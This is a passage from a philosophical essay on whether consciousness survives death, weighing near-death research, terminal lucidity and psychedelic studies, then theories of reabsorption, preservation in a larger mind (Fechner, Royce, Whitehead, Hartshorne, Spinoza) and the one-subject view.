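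Defenders think sceptics are too quick to explain such cases away. In *Comments on "Does Paranormal Perception Occur in Near-Death Experiences?"*, Greyson (2007) accuses Augustine of relying on unsubstantiated speculation from the popular media, but agrees that addressing Augustine's concerns would improve the research. A related criticism in the encyclopedia is that Augustine suggests ordinary explanations without doing much to establish that they apply in particular cases. This is a reasonable complaint about any one case, but a case with missing information is still not good evidence for survival.

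### Dying brains and the 2025 model

Brain activity does not always stop as soon as the heart does. In 2013, Jimo Borjigin and colleagues found a brief surge of organised brain activity in nine rats within 30 seconds of cardiac arrest. In 2023, her group examined recordings from four comatose patients who had died after doctors withdrew their ventilators. Two of them had a surge of fast gamma activity, partly in areas at the back of the brain that some researchers link to consciousness.

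Both patients had a history of seizures, and neither lived to say whether they had felt anything. The recordings show that a dying brain can be active enough to make an experience a serious possibility, but not that either patient had one.

In 2025 Charlotte Martial and colleagues combined much of this work in a model called NEPTUNE. As blood flow fails, oxygen falls and carbon dioxide rises in the brain, which makes neurons more excitable and releases large amounts of chemical messengers. Serotonin might cause vivid imagery and, along with endorphins, calm. A disturbance where the temporal and parietal lobes meet could make a person feel outside her body, since electrical stimulation there can do something similar. The researchers add that some people may be psychologically more prone to these experiences, which may have evolved from the way animals play dead when a predator attacks.

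Bruce Greyson and Marieta Pehlivanova replied that the illusions caused by stimulating the brain are unlike the out-of-body experiences people report near death. They also thought that Martial and colleagues had left out evidence that did not fit, including reports of accurate perception. Another difficulty is that mountaineers have had near-death experiences while falling, when their oxygen supply was still normal. Martial and colleagues can reply that fear sets off some of the same processes, but that would mean the failing blood supply explains less than it first seemed to.

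NEPTUNE is a set of hypotheses about how several causes might work together, and researchers have not tested most of it in dying people. But gaps in the model are not evidence that the mind leaves the body. The transmission theory does not explain why people see tunnels or why so many feel calm.

### Terminal lucidity

People with severe dementia sometimes become clear-headed shortly before they die. Alexander Batthyány and Greyson published a study in 2021 of 124 patients who had such episodes. Witnesses reported that more than 80 per cent of the patients fully regained their memory, sense of where they were and ability to converse. Most died within hours or days.

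If these reports are accurate, dementia can make memories inaccessible without destroying them. This supports the idea that damage only blocks access, but the memories might still have been stored in the brain. In 2016, Dheeraj Roy and colleagues studied mice that were in the early stages of an Alzheimer's-like disease and could not recall a place where they had received a shock. When the researchers used light to activate the cells involved in learning about the place, the mice froze in fear again, which showed that the memory was still in their brains.

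The transmission theory does not clearly predict terminal lucidity. Stokes notes that if a damaged brain transmits badly, it should keep doing so until it is repaired. A filter that breaks down near death would explain it better, but then lucidity should be common, and it seems to be rare. Palmer suspects that many cases go unreported. He also mentions the psychologist Susan Blackmore's physical explanation that cells which inhibit brain activity may run out of oxygen before cells which excite it. This happens in rats, but he knows of no such evidence in humans.

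Augustine suspects that some of these episodes are ordinary good days that people remember because a death followed. Reports collected after the event cannot rule this out. Researchers would have to follow dementia patients from well before death and record every lucid episode, whether or not the patient died soon after.

### Psychedelics and the idea of a filter

In 2012 Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues gave psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 30 volunteers and scanned their brains. Blood flow and related signals fell, especially in regions that connect many parts of the brain, although the researchers had expected more activity. The drug's effects were stronger in people with larger decreases. Kastrup has argued that this is what we should expect if brains limit consciousness, and that it is hard to reconcile with the view that they produce it.

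Later results are more mixed. When the same group gave LSD to 20 people, blood flow increased in the visual cortex, and the increase was correlated with more vivid hallucinations. In 2017 Michael Schartner and colleagues found that brain signals became more varied under psilocybin, LSD and ketamine. In 2024 Joshua Siegel and colleagues reported that psilocybin disrupted the usual coordination between brain regions. A rich experience may depend more on the pattern of brain activity than on its total amount, and physicalism doesn't imply otherwise. Some brain activity also suppresses other activity, so a reduction in one place can allow more activity elsewhere.

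Anaesthetics are harder for the filter theory to explain. They can reduce brain activity far more than psilocybin does, and usually leave people with no experience that they can report. If less activity meant more consciousness, a patient under deep anaesthesia should have a richer experience than someone on psilocybin. A defender of the theory could reply that only certain regions do the filtering. But then research on psychedelics would only show what happens when those regions quieten and the rest of the brain keeps working, whereas in death the whole brain stops.

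### What a successful test would show

If ten patients in a future version of AWARE II correctly described the image on the tablet, the result would be astonishing and hard to explain with what is now known about brains. It still would not be enough to show that people survive death.

Sudduth explains why with what he calls the problem of auxiliary assumptions. The bare claim that minds survive death does not predict that anyone will read a tablet in a hospital. We would have to add that a mind outside its body can see without eyes, stays in the room, takes an interest in the tablet, and can later pass the memory to a recovering brain. None of this follows from survival, and someone with a different picture of the afterlife could deny all of it. If survivalists may add such assumptions, so may their opponents. One rival explanation is that living people have psychic powers, and the patient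 saw the image by clairvoyance while her brain was working.

The same problem came up in 2021, when the Bigelow Institute for Consciousness Studies held a competition for essays proving survival beyond reasonable doubt. Augustine criticised eight of the prominent winners. Braude, Barušs and colleagues (2022), in *Not So Fast*, replied that Augustine had mixed reasonable criticisms with some of the most "trite and superficial" ones. Sudduth, who counts Braude as a mentor, mostly sided with Augustine. He thought many of the essayists told stories without explaining why the survival hypothesis made the evidence more likely than rival hypotheses did.

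A reply to Augustine in *Letters to the Editor* (2017) argues that the two sides read ambiguous near-death cases differently because they started with different views on how likely it is that a mind can exist independently of the brain. This may be true, but a case that persuades only people who already found survival plausible has not given anyone else much reason to change their mind.

Sudduth used to believe in personal survival and is now agnostic. He points out that losing your reasons for believing something does not by itself give you a reason to think it false. He is right about near-death experiences, since people might still survive death even if every report had an ordinary explanation. But brain injuries do give us a reason to doubt that a person's memory and character continue without her brain.

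## Reabsorption: consciousness going on without the person

Someone can accept that a person's memory and character depend on her brain and still hope that her consciousness outlasts it. People who hope for this often compare death to a drop of water returning to the ocean. The comparison describes reabsorption, the supposed return of an individual consciousness to the universal consciousness it came from.

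### What happens to the drop

When a raindrop falls into the sea, all its water is still there. Whether the drop is still there depends on what a drop is. If it is just a quantity of water, it still exists, although currents will eventually scatter its molecules around the world. If it is a small, round body of water with its own surface, it stopped existing when it hit the sea.

The comparison also suggests that each of us has our own portion of consciousness, as a drop has its own water. In *Reflections on the doctrine of a single universal spirit*, written in 1702, Leibniz objected that this defeats the purpose of the image. If the ocean consists of drops, the universal spirit is only a collection of individual souls, as a swarm is a collection of bees. A drop that rejoined the others would still be an individual soul, because Leibniz believed that every being keeps all the impressions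 it has received. Some mystics of his time hoped that souls would rest in God and do nothing of their own. Leibniz thought this was impossible, since parts that did nothing could not make up a whole that did something.

A cosmopsychist can reply that the ocean is not made of drops, because the whole comes first. This avoids the swarm, but it also means that no portion of consciousness was ever Fiona's to bring back. A wave suits this view better than a drop. Gäb takes the comparison from a Buddhist text, the *Lankavatara Sutra*, and says that a wave was never really separate from the ocean. Nor did it have its own water, since a wave travels across the sea while the water mostly moves up and down in place. But the wave ends when the sea becomes calm, just as one of Shani's whirlpools ends when it subsides.

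### Averroes and the man who thinks

The twelfth-century Andalusian philosopher Averroes developed a version of the idea that concerned thinking, not consciousness in general. According to Taylor, Averroes held in his *Long Commentary* on Aristotle's *De Anima* that two separate intellectual substances make human thinking possible. One makes things intelligible, and the other, the "possible intellect", receives what we understand. Averroes thought that all human beings share a single possible intellect.

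Any triangle you see or picture has a particular size and shape, but a geometer understands triangles in general. Averroes's followers argued that a body can receive things only as particulars, so an intellect that understands what is general cannot belong to a body. Aristotelians also thought that matter makes things of the same kind distinct. Two identical coins, for example, are distinct because they are different pieces of metal. An intellect without matter would then have nothing to divide it into a separate intellect for each person.

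Leibniz reports another argument for a shared intellect. Many Aristotelians believed that humans had always existed. If every human soul survived death, there would now be infinitely many souls, which they considered impossible. Leibniz replied that nobody had shown that there can't be infinitely many things, or that humanity has always existed. Even if it has, a fixed number of souls might be reborn repeatedly, as the Pythagoreans believed.

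Averroes still had to explain how a thought in the shared intellect could be Socrates's thought. He answered that Socrates's senses supply mental images, from which the intellect draws a general idea. The idea exists potentially in the images and actually in the intellect, and this connection is supposed to make it true that Socrates understands.

Aquinas, in *De unitate intellectus contra Averroistas* ("On the unity of the intellect, against the Averroists", 1270), argued that the connection is the wrong kind. When you look at a painted wall, its colour is connected with what is in your sight, but this means only that you see the wall, not that the wall sees. In the same way, Averroes's theory would imply only that the intellect understands Socrates's images, not that Socrates understands anything. Aquinas thought it obvious that "this singular man understands", and added that anyone who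 denied this about himself was not worth debating.

He also pointed out that if the intellect is the only immortal part of the soul, and everyone shares one intellect, then only that intellect remains of human souls after death, and nobody is left to reward or punish. Its survival would not continue anyone's felt experience, because in Averroes's theory sensations and mental images belong to the individual and depend on the body.

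Aquinas's objection does not show that Socrates has an immortal soul, since a physicalist can agree that Socrates thinks and say that he does it with his brain. But a similar objection applies to modern theories of a universal consciousness. Suppose Fiona hears a bell. If the universal consciousness hears it through her ears and she does not, then she is like the wall in Aquinas's objection. If she hears it because she is the universal consciousness, then by the same reasoning so is Fred, and it is hard to see how they could be two people. To avoid both results, a believer in reabsorption has to say that Fiona has experiences of her own, and then explain what happens to her when she dies.

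### Schopenhauer's one will

The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer rejected both the Christian belief in resurrection and the materialist belief that death is annihilation. He held that the world we perceive is only an appearance shaped by our minds. What appears to us is a single blind striving, which he called the will and which we know from our own hunger and pain. Gäb finds three premises in his argument about death:

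1. Everything that exists is either the one will or an appearance of it.
2. Nothing comes from nothing, and nothing that exists can become nothing.
3. Time is ideal, meaning that it belongs only to appearances and is not ultimately real.

The will is therefore outside time and can neither begin nor end. Fiona is an appearance in time, so as an individual she ends. But by the second premise she cannot become nothing. Schopenhauer concluded that she is eternal only as the will that appeared as her. He accepted the odd result that saying our inner being continues after death is just as true as saying it is destroyed.

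The second premise is plausible for the stuff things are made of, since a burning log turns into ash, gas and smoke, but it is much less plausible for appearances. A rainbow can disappear completely without any stuff becoming nothing, because it was only how sunlit raindrops looked from a certain place. If Fiona is an appearance, she could end completely in the same way.

If the third premise is right and the will is outside time, the second premise's rule against becoming nothing doesn't apply to it, because becoming nothing happens at a time. The will also doesn't carry on after Fiona's death, for the same reason that Albahari's timeless consciousness doesn't. At most, Schopenhauer's premises establish that Fiona was an appearance of something timeless. He called this her true essence, but its existence need not be her existence, just as the existence of the matter that once made up Pythagoras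 is not his existence.

Schopenhauer also did not think that consciousness continues. He thought it depends on the brain, and wrote, "With death consciousness is certainly lost, but not what produced and maintained consciousness". What remains is the will, which then appears as other individuals, a process he called palingenesis. No chain of causes links a new individual to an old one, since causation too belongs only to appearances. He thought the two are neither strictly the same nor strictly different. A person can escape this process only by ceasing to want to exist, through contemplation and ascetic discipline. Schopenhauer said that what such people get instead of existence is, in our eyes, nothing.

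### Gäb's definition and his dilemma

Gäb uses Schopenhauer's theory and James's transmission theory to work out what non-personal immortality would be. Anyone who believes in it has to reconcile two claims:

1. The person I refer to as "I" ceases to exist at death, completely and irreversibly.
2. Something that I can properly call "I" does not cease to exist, although it is not the same person as me.

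Gäb defines someone as non-personally immortal if and only if she has ceased to exist as a person and some mental states after her death are sufficiently connected with her own. "Sufficiently" has to exclude cases such as a daughter's memories of her mother, which are also connected with the mother's mental states. Gäb requires that the dead person's mental states were in some way states of a larger, non-individual mind all along. He also excludes survival merely as matter, which even firm naturalists accept without calling it immortality.

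By this definition, it is doubtful that Schopenhauer believed in non-personal immortality, since a blind will has mental states only if striving counts as one. Gäb treats the will as a kind of mind, which is a generous reading. The definition also does not guarantee the second claim, because mental states connected with Fiona's could continue in a larger mind without anything in that mind being Fiona.

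Gäb sees no middle way between individual survival and annihilation. Suppose there is only one subject, as the philosopher Wolfgang Fasching argues. If my individual "I" merges with this subject when I die, I no longer exist. If I was this subject all along, I survive as an individual and was merely wrong about what I am.

The first half of the dilemma is convincing. If Fiona kept her own point of view inside the larger mind, that mind would have preserved her rather than reabsorbed her. This answers the objection that things can merge and still exist, as a company might remain a division of a larger one.

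The second half is less convincing, because it depends on what we mean by a person. Leibniz's forgetful King of China still has the soul he had before, but by Locke's test of memory he is a different person. If there is only one subject, perhaps it had Fiona's experiences and still exists, but remembers nothing of her life. The person would then have ended but the subject would not, so both of Gäb's claims would be true, which seems to be the middle way he could not find.

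To accept this view, we would have to believe that a single subject has everyone's experiences, which needs its own argument. We would also have to give up the idea of a return. If the subject in Fiona was always the only subject, it was never separate from the whole and doesn't go anywhere when she dies.

### Consciousness that belongs to nobody

Someone who doesn't want to say that there is only one subject could say instead that universal consciousness has no subject. Gäb thinks that the prospects of non-personal immortality depend on whether this makes sense. The main argument against it relies on intentionality, the feature of being about or directed at something:

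1. To be conscious is to be conscious of something.
2. Whatever appears in consciousness must appear to someone.
3. So there is no consciousness without a subject.

In this argument, a subject is only the side of an experience to which something appears, and it need not be a soul or any other lasting thing. Some philosophers reject the first premise because a headache doesn't seem to be about anything. Gäb notes that this would show only that there can be consciousness without an object, since a headache about nothing could still have a subject.

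So the second premise matters most. Perhaps it seems obvious only because we usually say that things appear "to" someone. Grammar can mislead us here, since "It is raining" has a subject, but we don't conclude that someone is doing the raining. Still, it is hard to understand how a pain could hurt if it hurt nobody. This is a good reason to doubt that consciousness can exist without a subject, though it doesn't prove that it can't.

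Albahari tries to make it conceivable that consciousness could go on without the person. She divides a subject into witness-consciousness, which is a bare awareness of being present, and a perspective, which is the particular place from which that awareness takes in the world. She suggests that the perspective depends on having objects to be aware of. If witness-consciousness could exist without objects, it would have no point of view, and so there would be no subject in her sense.

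To show what this might be like, Albahari imagines a "Cognisensory Deprivation Tank". You get in, and your senses shut down one after another, including the sense of where your limbs are. Then your thoughts, memories, mental images and emotions go too. Albahari finds it conceivable that your awareness stays as sharp as ever while it has less and less to be aware of. In the end, nothing would mark the passing of time or a boundary between you and the world, and awareness might seem boundless. Followers of Advaita Vedanta say that advanced meditators reach such a state, which they call *nirvikalpa samadhi*. Albahari compares someone who returns from it to a person who has always lived in a square room and assumes that space itself is square. Once that person has been outside, she can never think of space that way again, even back in the room.

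We can just as easily imagine consciousness in the tank ending once its objects are gone. It might be like a projector's light, which stays on the screen after the slides are removed one by one, or like a fire, which goes out when its logs are removed. We can't tell which from the thought experiment. Albahari allows that consciousness may require objects, and that an experience of pure awareness, if there is one, might not reveal anything true.

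She also appeals to our experience of time. Events come and go, but it always seems to be now. She suggests that this unmoving "now" comes from the witness, not the events. But we also think that the present would still exist if every living thing vanished. She proposes that we can accept both thoughts if witness-consciousness is universal and not confined to anyone's perspective. However, it is also always "here" wherever a person goes, and nobody concludes from this that everybody occupies one unmoving place. "Here" means the place where the speaker is, and "now" may work the same way.

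Fasching also draws on time, in an argument that Gäb reports. My childhood experiences are still mine although they are no longer present to me, so perhaps someone else's experiences could be mine without being present to me. The obvious reply is that my childhood experiences were once present to me, and I remember some of them, whereas the other person's never were. Even if Fasching is right, an experience that is mine has a subject, so his argument supports the view that there is one subject, not that there is none.

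Even if consciousness without a subject is possible, it may require a brain. The person in Albahari's tank still has a living one. Albahari mentions that pure awareness might also continue in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. If so, what survives Fiona's death is something she already had every night and didn't remember in the morning.

### Goff's formless consciousness

Goff makes a more modest claim in his book *Galileo's Error* (2019), which Kuske and Roelofs discuss. He writes that his individual mind "will unravel and cease to be at the moment of bodily death", but he suggests that one essential component, the formless consciousness that is the backdrop to all his experiences, does not end. He thinks this consciousness may be the ultimate nature of physical reality or an aspect of it.

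If he is right, consciousness continues after Fiona's death, but her memory and character do not, because nothing formless has either. Whether the same subject continues depends on what formless consciousness is. If it has no subject, none continues. If it is a subject, it was the subject of Fred's experiences as much as hers, and Gäb's dilemma applies again.

Although formless consciousness is an essential component of Fiona's mind, it need not be enough for her mind, or for her, to exist. An essential component of something can outlast it. Bread can't exist without flour, for example, but the flour existed before the bread. Goff's word "backdrop" suggests the same thing, since a theatre's backdrop may still be hanging after the play has closed.

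### What mystical experience can support

Gäb thinks the best evidence for consciousness beyond the individual may be the testimony of mystics. Kuske and Roelofs describe the typical experience as a loss or boundless expansion of the self, with feelings of unity, love and bliss and a conviction of having learned something fundamental. It can happen during meditation, after taking psychedelic drugs, in moments of agony, in the middle of everyday activities, and as a symptom of some kinds of epilepsy. Because people in many cultures and periods report similar experiences, they call for an explanation. Kuske and Roelofs consider three:

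1. The experiences accurately reveal something supernatural, beyond the physical world.
2. They accurately reveal an aspect of the physical world itself.
3. They are illusions, though perhaps useful or valuable ones.

Many scientifically minded people reject the first because they see no other reason to believe in a supernatural realm. Goff agrees, but points out that a panpsychist can accept the second. The atheist writer Sam Harris thinks that mystical experiences can teach us about our own minds but not about the universe. If the universe is conscious at the most basic level, someone who experienced consciousness without its usual contents might be learning about both.

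This makes the second explanation possible but gives little reason to accept it. In *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* (Ferriss, 2025), Goff says he became a panpsychist for "cold-blooded, intellectual reasons", not because of mystical experience, though he is open to thinking about such experiences. People who already find those reasons persuasive may treat mystical experiences as some further support. For everyone else, the third explanation accounts for the similarities at least as well, because people everywhere have similar brains.

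Both meditation and psychedelics can change communication within the default mode network, a group of brain regions, when people feel their sense of self dissolve. Some researchers think that in certain epileptic seizures, a circuit that checks the brain's predictions registers them as more accurate than they are, which produces a feeling of blissful union. As Kuske and Roelofs say, finding a mechanism does not show that an experience is an illusion, since seeing a tree has a mechanism too. But a tree normally helps explain why someone sees it, whereas the faulty circuit would produce a conviction of unity whether or not everything was one. A panpsychist can suggest that the seizure removes what usually hides the unity, but brain recordings could not distinguish this from the simpler view that the seizure creates the feeling.

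Mystics also disagree on the question that matters here, whether universal consciousness has no subject, one subject or many. A Buddhist may report that there was no self, an Advaitin that there was only one, and a Christian that her soul was united with God, though in many Christian accounts the two remain distinct. Some descriptions are deliberately paradoxical, for example that black is white without ceasing to be black. If the experiences are alike, they do not settle the question, and the reports probably differ because of what people believed beforehand.

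It is also difficult to know afterwards that an experience had no subject. A meditator who says that nobody was there is relying on her memory, and people usually remember experiences that they themselves had. Kant's series of thinking substances shows that someone could remember an experience she didn't have. But the meditator may simply not have been thinking about herself, just as people absorbed in a film don't think about themselves even though they are watching it.

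Mystical experiences do not usually convince people that they will survive as individuals. Kuske and Roelofs quote a description of cancer patients who had profound mystical experiences. The patients were not necessarily convinced of personal immortality, but they felt so sure of a state of consciousness outside time that it hardly mattered to them whether their everyday personality survived. However, an experience that seems timeless can last only twenty minutes, and everyone who has described one had a living brain throughout and kept their own memories afterward.

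## Being preserved in a larger mind

Some philosophers think a larger mind would preserve all of Fiona's memory and character after her death, whereas reabsorption into a universal consciousness would preserve none of it.

Suppose Fiona dies with three chapters of a detective novel left to read. A perfect record of her life would include every page she read, her suspicions about the butler and her impatience to find out who did it. It would not include her finding out, because she never did, and adding that would make the record false. If Fiona were still living, she might learn the answer, or get bored and stop caring. So a theory on which she goes on living has to allow for new experiences that are her own.

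### Fechner's earth-mind

Gustav Fechner, the psychologist from whom James took the idea of a threshold, believed that the whole universe is alive and conscious. James explains the theory in *Concerning Fechner*, a lecture in *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), by comparing people to sense organs. Your eye can't detect what your skin feels, yet both sensations enter your consciousness, where you can compare them. Fechner thought that your mind and your neighbour's enter the earth's consciousness in the same way, that the earth's enters the solar system's, and so on up to God. In this theory, each wider mind is aware of the narrower minds within it, which are unaware of the wider one.

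The earth has no brain, but Fechner argued that it doesn't need one to have a mind. An animal needs a brain to fit its movements to things outside it, he said, whereas the earth has no limbs and already contains nearly everything it needs. He added that if nerve fibres are enough to unite sights and sounds in one mind, the physical connections between people might be enough to unite their minds too. This makes an earth-mind harder to rule out but gives little reason to believe in one, since nobody knows why nerve fibres would unite sensations.

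While a person lives, James says, the earth perceives through her. When she dies, it is as if an eye of the world had closed. The earth receives no new perceptions through her, but it keeps its memories of the old ones, and these go on forming connections with other memories.

This does not yet amount to living on. When you connect a childhood holiday with something you read last week, the new thought doesn't occur to the child on the beach. Similarly, if the earth connects Fiona's suspicions with someone else's memory of the last chapter, the earth, not Fiona, has solved the mystery. Fechner asked people who feared losing their personality whether a visual sensation becomes less distinct when it enters a person's wider consciousness. It doesn't, but someone is having that sensation now, whereas death leaves only memories. According to James, Fechner himself thought sensations enter the larger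 mind directly and memories are copies of them.

Fechner promised much more than a store of memories, though. *The little book of life after death* (1904), first published in German in 1836, describes death as a second birth. Just as an unborn child grows eyes that it can't yet use, a living person forms a second body out of her effects on other people and on nature, and she wakes up in it when she dies. At first the dead are as bewildered as newborn babies, but they learn to perceive the world from within, recover everything they had forgotten and share one another's thoughts, so Fiona could find out who did it.

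Fechner's argument that this second body would be Fiona's starts from ageing. An old man has none of the atoms he had as a child, but his body carries on the effects of the child's body, and the same consciousness goes with it. The world Fiona has changed also carries on the effects of her body, so Fechner concluded that her consciousness could go with that. But the old man has a living brain that holds those effects together, while Fiona's are scattered among letters, habits and other people's memories, where they mix with everyone else's. Fechner compares this to a letter written in two directions, with one set of lines crossing the other. Each set is legible because it makes sense by itself, but someone still has to read it, and the coherence of the lines doesn't make the letter conscious.

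He also told readers who feared flowing back into the universal consciousness that branches do not go back into a tree's trunk. But elsewhere in the same book, he expects all souls to be "absorbed into the divine" eventually. He seems to have thought that an absorbed soul could remain an individual, as a branch does while being part of a tree. The comparison does not show that the soul would last, however, because a tree can outlive its branches.

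### Is Fiona a thing or a feature?

Fechner assumed that a larger mind could preserve a person. The British idealists disagreed among themselves about this, and the Aristotelian Society held a debate on it in London in July 1918. The two camps were the absolute idealists, led by Bernard Bosanquet, and the personal idealists, led by Andrew Seth Pringle-Pattison (Trakakis 2022, *Life and finite individuality*).

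They asked whether finite individuals are "substantive" or "adjectival". An apple is substantive because it exists in its own right, while its greenness is adjectival because it is only a way the apple is. Bosanquet thought that only the Absolute, the single reality that includes everything, is fully substantive. In his view, the most accurate way to say "Fiona is afraid" would be something like "Reality is such that, in Fiona, it is afraid."

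Bosanquet considered two arguments for calling people substantive. The first is that they exist as individual things, but so does a doorknob or part of one, so this shows nothing special about people. The second is that in morality and religion, a person takes herself to be free, responsible and unified. Bosanquet replied that she doesn't find this unity in herself as she is. She may resolve to be patient and then lose her temper, so the unified self is partly something she is trying to become. According to a summary in the Gifford Archives, he also thought our sense of being distinct is an illusion that comes from our inability to have one another's feelings.

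Pringle-Pattison agreed that nothing exists in isolation, but he denied that a thing must be self-contained to be an individual. Bengtsson (2016), in *In Defence of the Personal Idealist Conception of the Finite Self, 1*, agrees with him and adds that Bosanquet confused the person who has experiences with the experiences themselves. However much of the world Fiona experiences, she is still the one experiencing it. This objection is fair, though Parfit would deny that there is any subject separate from the experiences.

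If Bosanquet is right, Fiona's death is a change in the Absolute, much as ripening is a change in an apple. The Absolute may preserve whatever was valuable in her life, but this gives her no further experiences. Bosanquet thought preserving that value mattered more than her survival. In *The Destiny of the Individual Person*, a later Gifford lecturer found it strange that Bosanquet accepted Keats's description of the world as a vale of "Soul-making", given how little he thought souls amounted to.

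If Pringle-Pattison is right, Fiona is more than a feature of something else, but she could still end, as apples do. In *The Idea of Immortality* (1922), he called immortality neither a natural possession nor a talismanic gift, and he based his main argument for it on God's perfection.

### Royce's argument for lasting individuals

The American idealist Josiah Royce also believed in a single mind that includes everything, but he thought this was a reason to expect individuals to last. In *The Conception of Immortality*, Royce (1900) begins by asking what makes someone an individual. Suppose you list everything about Abraham Lincoln's appearance, character and career. A second man could in principle fit the whole list without being Lincoln, so a description can only pick out a type. Royce thought love offered a better clue, because someone who loves Fiona will not accept an exact replica of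 her. He concluded that an individual is something that fulfils a purpose nothing else could fulfil.

His argument for immortality then runs roughly as follows:

1. The world as a whole uniquely fulfils God's purpose.
2. So every person has a place in it that nobody else could fill.
3. Nobody's individuality is fully expressed in this life, even to herself.
4. Because each life is part of God's, her individuality must be fully and consciously expressed somewhere.
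5. So she has a conscious life beyond the one between birth and death.

The fourth step is the weakest. Royce compared people to the stones of a cathedral, each with a unique place, but nobody expects the stones to have a further life. He admitted that the comparison was inadequate, since people are conscious and have their own purposes. But a whole can succeed when some of its parts fail. A novelist may need a character to die without learning the truth, and God's purpose might require Fiona's life to be cut short when it was.

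The conclusion is also less hopeful than it looks, because Royce says that the further life continues this one in meaning, "although not at all necessarily in time or in space". He believed that God is conscious of the whole of time at once. He compares this to the way we hear a short musical phrase as a whole, although its notes come one after another. A mind with a long enough span could take in all of history that way. God would then be conscious of Fiona's whole life at once, but that wouldn't add any experiences to it. Royce did think that Fiona herself would be conscious of what her life had meant. But if this consciousness is outside time, it is hard to see how she could come to know something she hadn't known before.

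### Whitehead's objective immortality

In *Process and Reality* (1929), the English mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued that the world consists of very brief experiences, which he called actual occasions. Electrons are made of them as well as people, so his view is a form of panpsychism. An occasion of Fiona's, as she listens to a tune, goes through four stages:

1. It begins by feeling earlier occasions. Her experience of the third note takes in her experience of the second.
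2. It combines what it feels into a single experience with a character of its own. To Fiona, the third note sounds like the end of a phrase.
3. Once complete, it perishes as a subject. It can't feel anything more.
4. Later occasions feel it as part of their past. The fourth note sounds the way it does partly because she has just heard the third.

Whitehead called the result objective immortality. The experience is no longer a subject, but it lasts as an object, something later subjects feel.

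When Fiona dies, her last experience undergoes only what all her earlier ones already have. But each earlier experience passed most of its content to another of hers, with the same memories and plans, whereas the last passes only to other people and the things around her, which take up very little of it. Living on therefore can't consist in objective immortality, because Fiona's experiences have that whether or not she has any more of them.

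Ordinary occasions also feel the past selectively, so most of it fades. Whitehead regarded this loss as the deepest evil in the temporal world. He thought God makes up for it by feeling every occasion and keeping it.

### Hartshorne's perfect memory

Charles Hartshorne, an American philosopher who developed Whitehead's ideas, explained immortality almost entirely in terms of God's memory. Human memory leaves most things out, but he believed that God forgets nothing, so Fiona's life will be as vivid to God in a thousand years as it was to her. Hartshorne compared a life to a book. Death writes "The End" on the last page but does not destroy the book. He also didn't think a person's life should continue after death. He thought a person, like a musical theme, had a limited number of worthwhile variations, and that only God could go on for ever without becoming monotonous.

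Hartshorne's God would know who the murderer was, remember that Fiona suspected the butler, and perhaps find this funny. These new experiences would be God's rather than Fiona's.

A perfect memory might keep more than information. If God remembers Fiona's impatience exactly as it felt, she may in some sense still be feeling it. The theologian Marjorie Suchocki argued in *The End of Evil* (1988) that experiences keep their own immediacy in God and that God transforms them. If the impatience stays exactly as it was, or God replays it, Fiona could never notice, because noticing would be a new experience and so not part of what God remembers. If the impatience changes, something new happens, but an experience that lasted a fraction of a second then has to become a subject that can develop, which Whitehead's third stage seems to rule out.

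### Griffin's case for new experience

David Ray Griffin, an American process theologian, argued that Whitehead's kind of panpsychism also allows a person to go on having experiences after death. In his view, a mind is a series of occasions distinct from those in the brain cells, although the two constantly affect each other. Each occasion feels earlier ones directly, and seeing and hearing are elaborate forms of this more basic feeling. So the series could in principle continue without a brain or sense organs, feeling its own past and other minds.

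Whitehead wrote in *Religion in the Making* (1926) that his philosophy was neutral about survival after death and that only more specific evidence could settle the question. Griffin thought he had found such evidence in reports of apparitions, mediums, near-death experiences and children who seem to remember earlier lives, which he reviewed in *Parapsychology, Philosophy, and Spirituality* (1997).

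On Griffin's view, unlike Hartshorne's, Fiona could go on learning and changing her mind after death. But his theory shows only that this is possible, and it makes amnesia harder to explain. If a mind can feel its own past directly, Henry Molaison should have been able to feel what he had experienced an hour earlier, even though surgeons had removed part of his brain. Griffin could reply that a living mind has the same memory gaps as its brain, but then it would be odd if losing the whole brain restored the missing memories, which is also a problem for the idea that a second copy of our memories exists.

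### Spinoza's eternal part of the mind

In the *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza says that the human mind cannot be completely destroyed with the body, and that an eternal part of it remains. But two propositions earlier, he says that the mind can imagine things and remember the past only while the body lasts. He also denies that eternity has anything to do with time, so the eternal part, like Albahari's timeless consciousness, doesn't continue after death.

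According to Spinoza, the eternal part of Fiona's mind is God's idea of the essence of her body, which is roughly what makes it the particular body it is. Suppose you draw a triangle and rub it out a minute later. The truth that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles did not begin or end with the drawing. Spinoza thought that the more a person understands things in this timeless way, the larger the eternal part of her mind is and the less she has to fear from death.

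The part of the mind that Spinoza considered eternal may not be very personal. If Fiona and Fred both understand the same theorem, it is hard to say how her understanding differs from his once we leave out their senses and memories. Spinoza could answer that each mind also includes the idea of its own body. Even so, nothing new can happen in something outside time. Spinoza was clear about this, and complained that most people confuse eternity with duration and expect memory to continue after death.

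### The past as a place

Fiona's experiences could be permanent even without a larger mind to keep them. Eternalists believe that past, present and future events are equally real, just as near and distant places are. On this view, her death would not make her experiences any less real. Physicalists can believe this as easily as panpsychists can.

The main argument that the past and future are as real as the present comes from special relativity, which implies that what is happening "now" in a distant place depends on how you are moving. The physicist Roger Penrose gives the example of two people walking past each other in the street. The Andromeda galaxy is about two and a half million light years away, so even at walking speed, what is happening there "now" differs by several days between them. If neither walker's "now" is the correct one, it is hard to maintain that only the present is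 real. Opponents reply that one of them may be correct, even though no physicist could find out which.

When Einstein's friend Michele Besso died in March 1955, Einstein wrote to the family that for believing physicists the distinction between past, present and future is only a stubborn illusion. He meant this as a comfort, and it does answer the fear that death will make it as if a person had never lived. But if Fiona dies in 2030, her earlier years can be real without her existing in 2031, just as a town can be real without extending to the sea. Eternalism also preserves her toothaches and her fear of death as much as her happiest days. Royce's theory adds a God who is aware of all these moments together, but neither theory adds a later moment in which Fiona reads the last three chapters.

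## The view that there is only one subject

Fiona is terrified of dying, and Fred is excited about being reincarnated. On the one-subject view, a single subject has both feelings, along with every other experience that any conscious being ever has. Almost everyone would say instead that the two feelings have different subjects. The one-subject view does not mean that people are very alike or can read one another's minds, and Fiona still knows nothing of Fred's excitement unless he tells her. Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* describes the view as more a theory of personal identity than of consciousness.

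Believers in reabsorption think that Fiona's consciousness returns to a larger one when she dies. On the one-subject view, nothing returns, because the subject that lived her life was already living Fred's. Hedda Hassel Mørch explains the difference in Nautilus' *Is Everyone the Same Person?* (2025) with Andy Weir's short story "The Egg". In the story, a man dies and learns that he will be reincarnated as every human being in turn, including his family and friends, whereas on the one-subject view he is already living all those lives.

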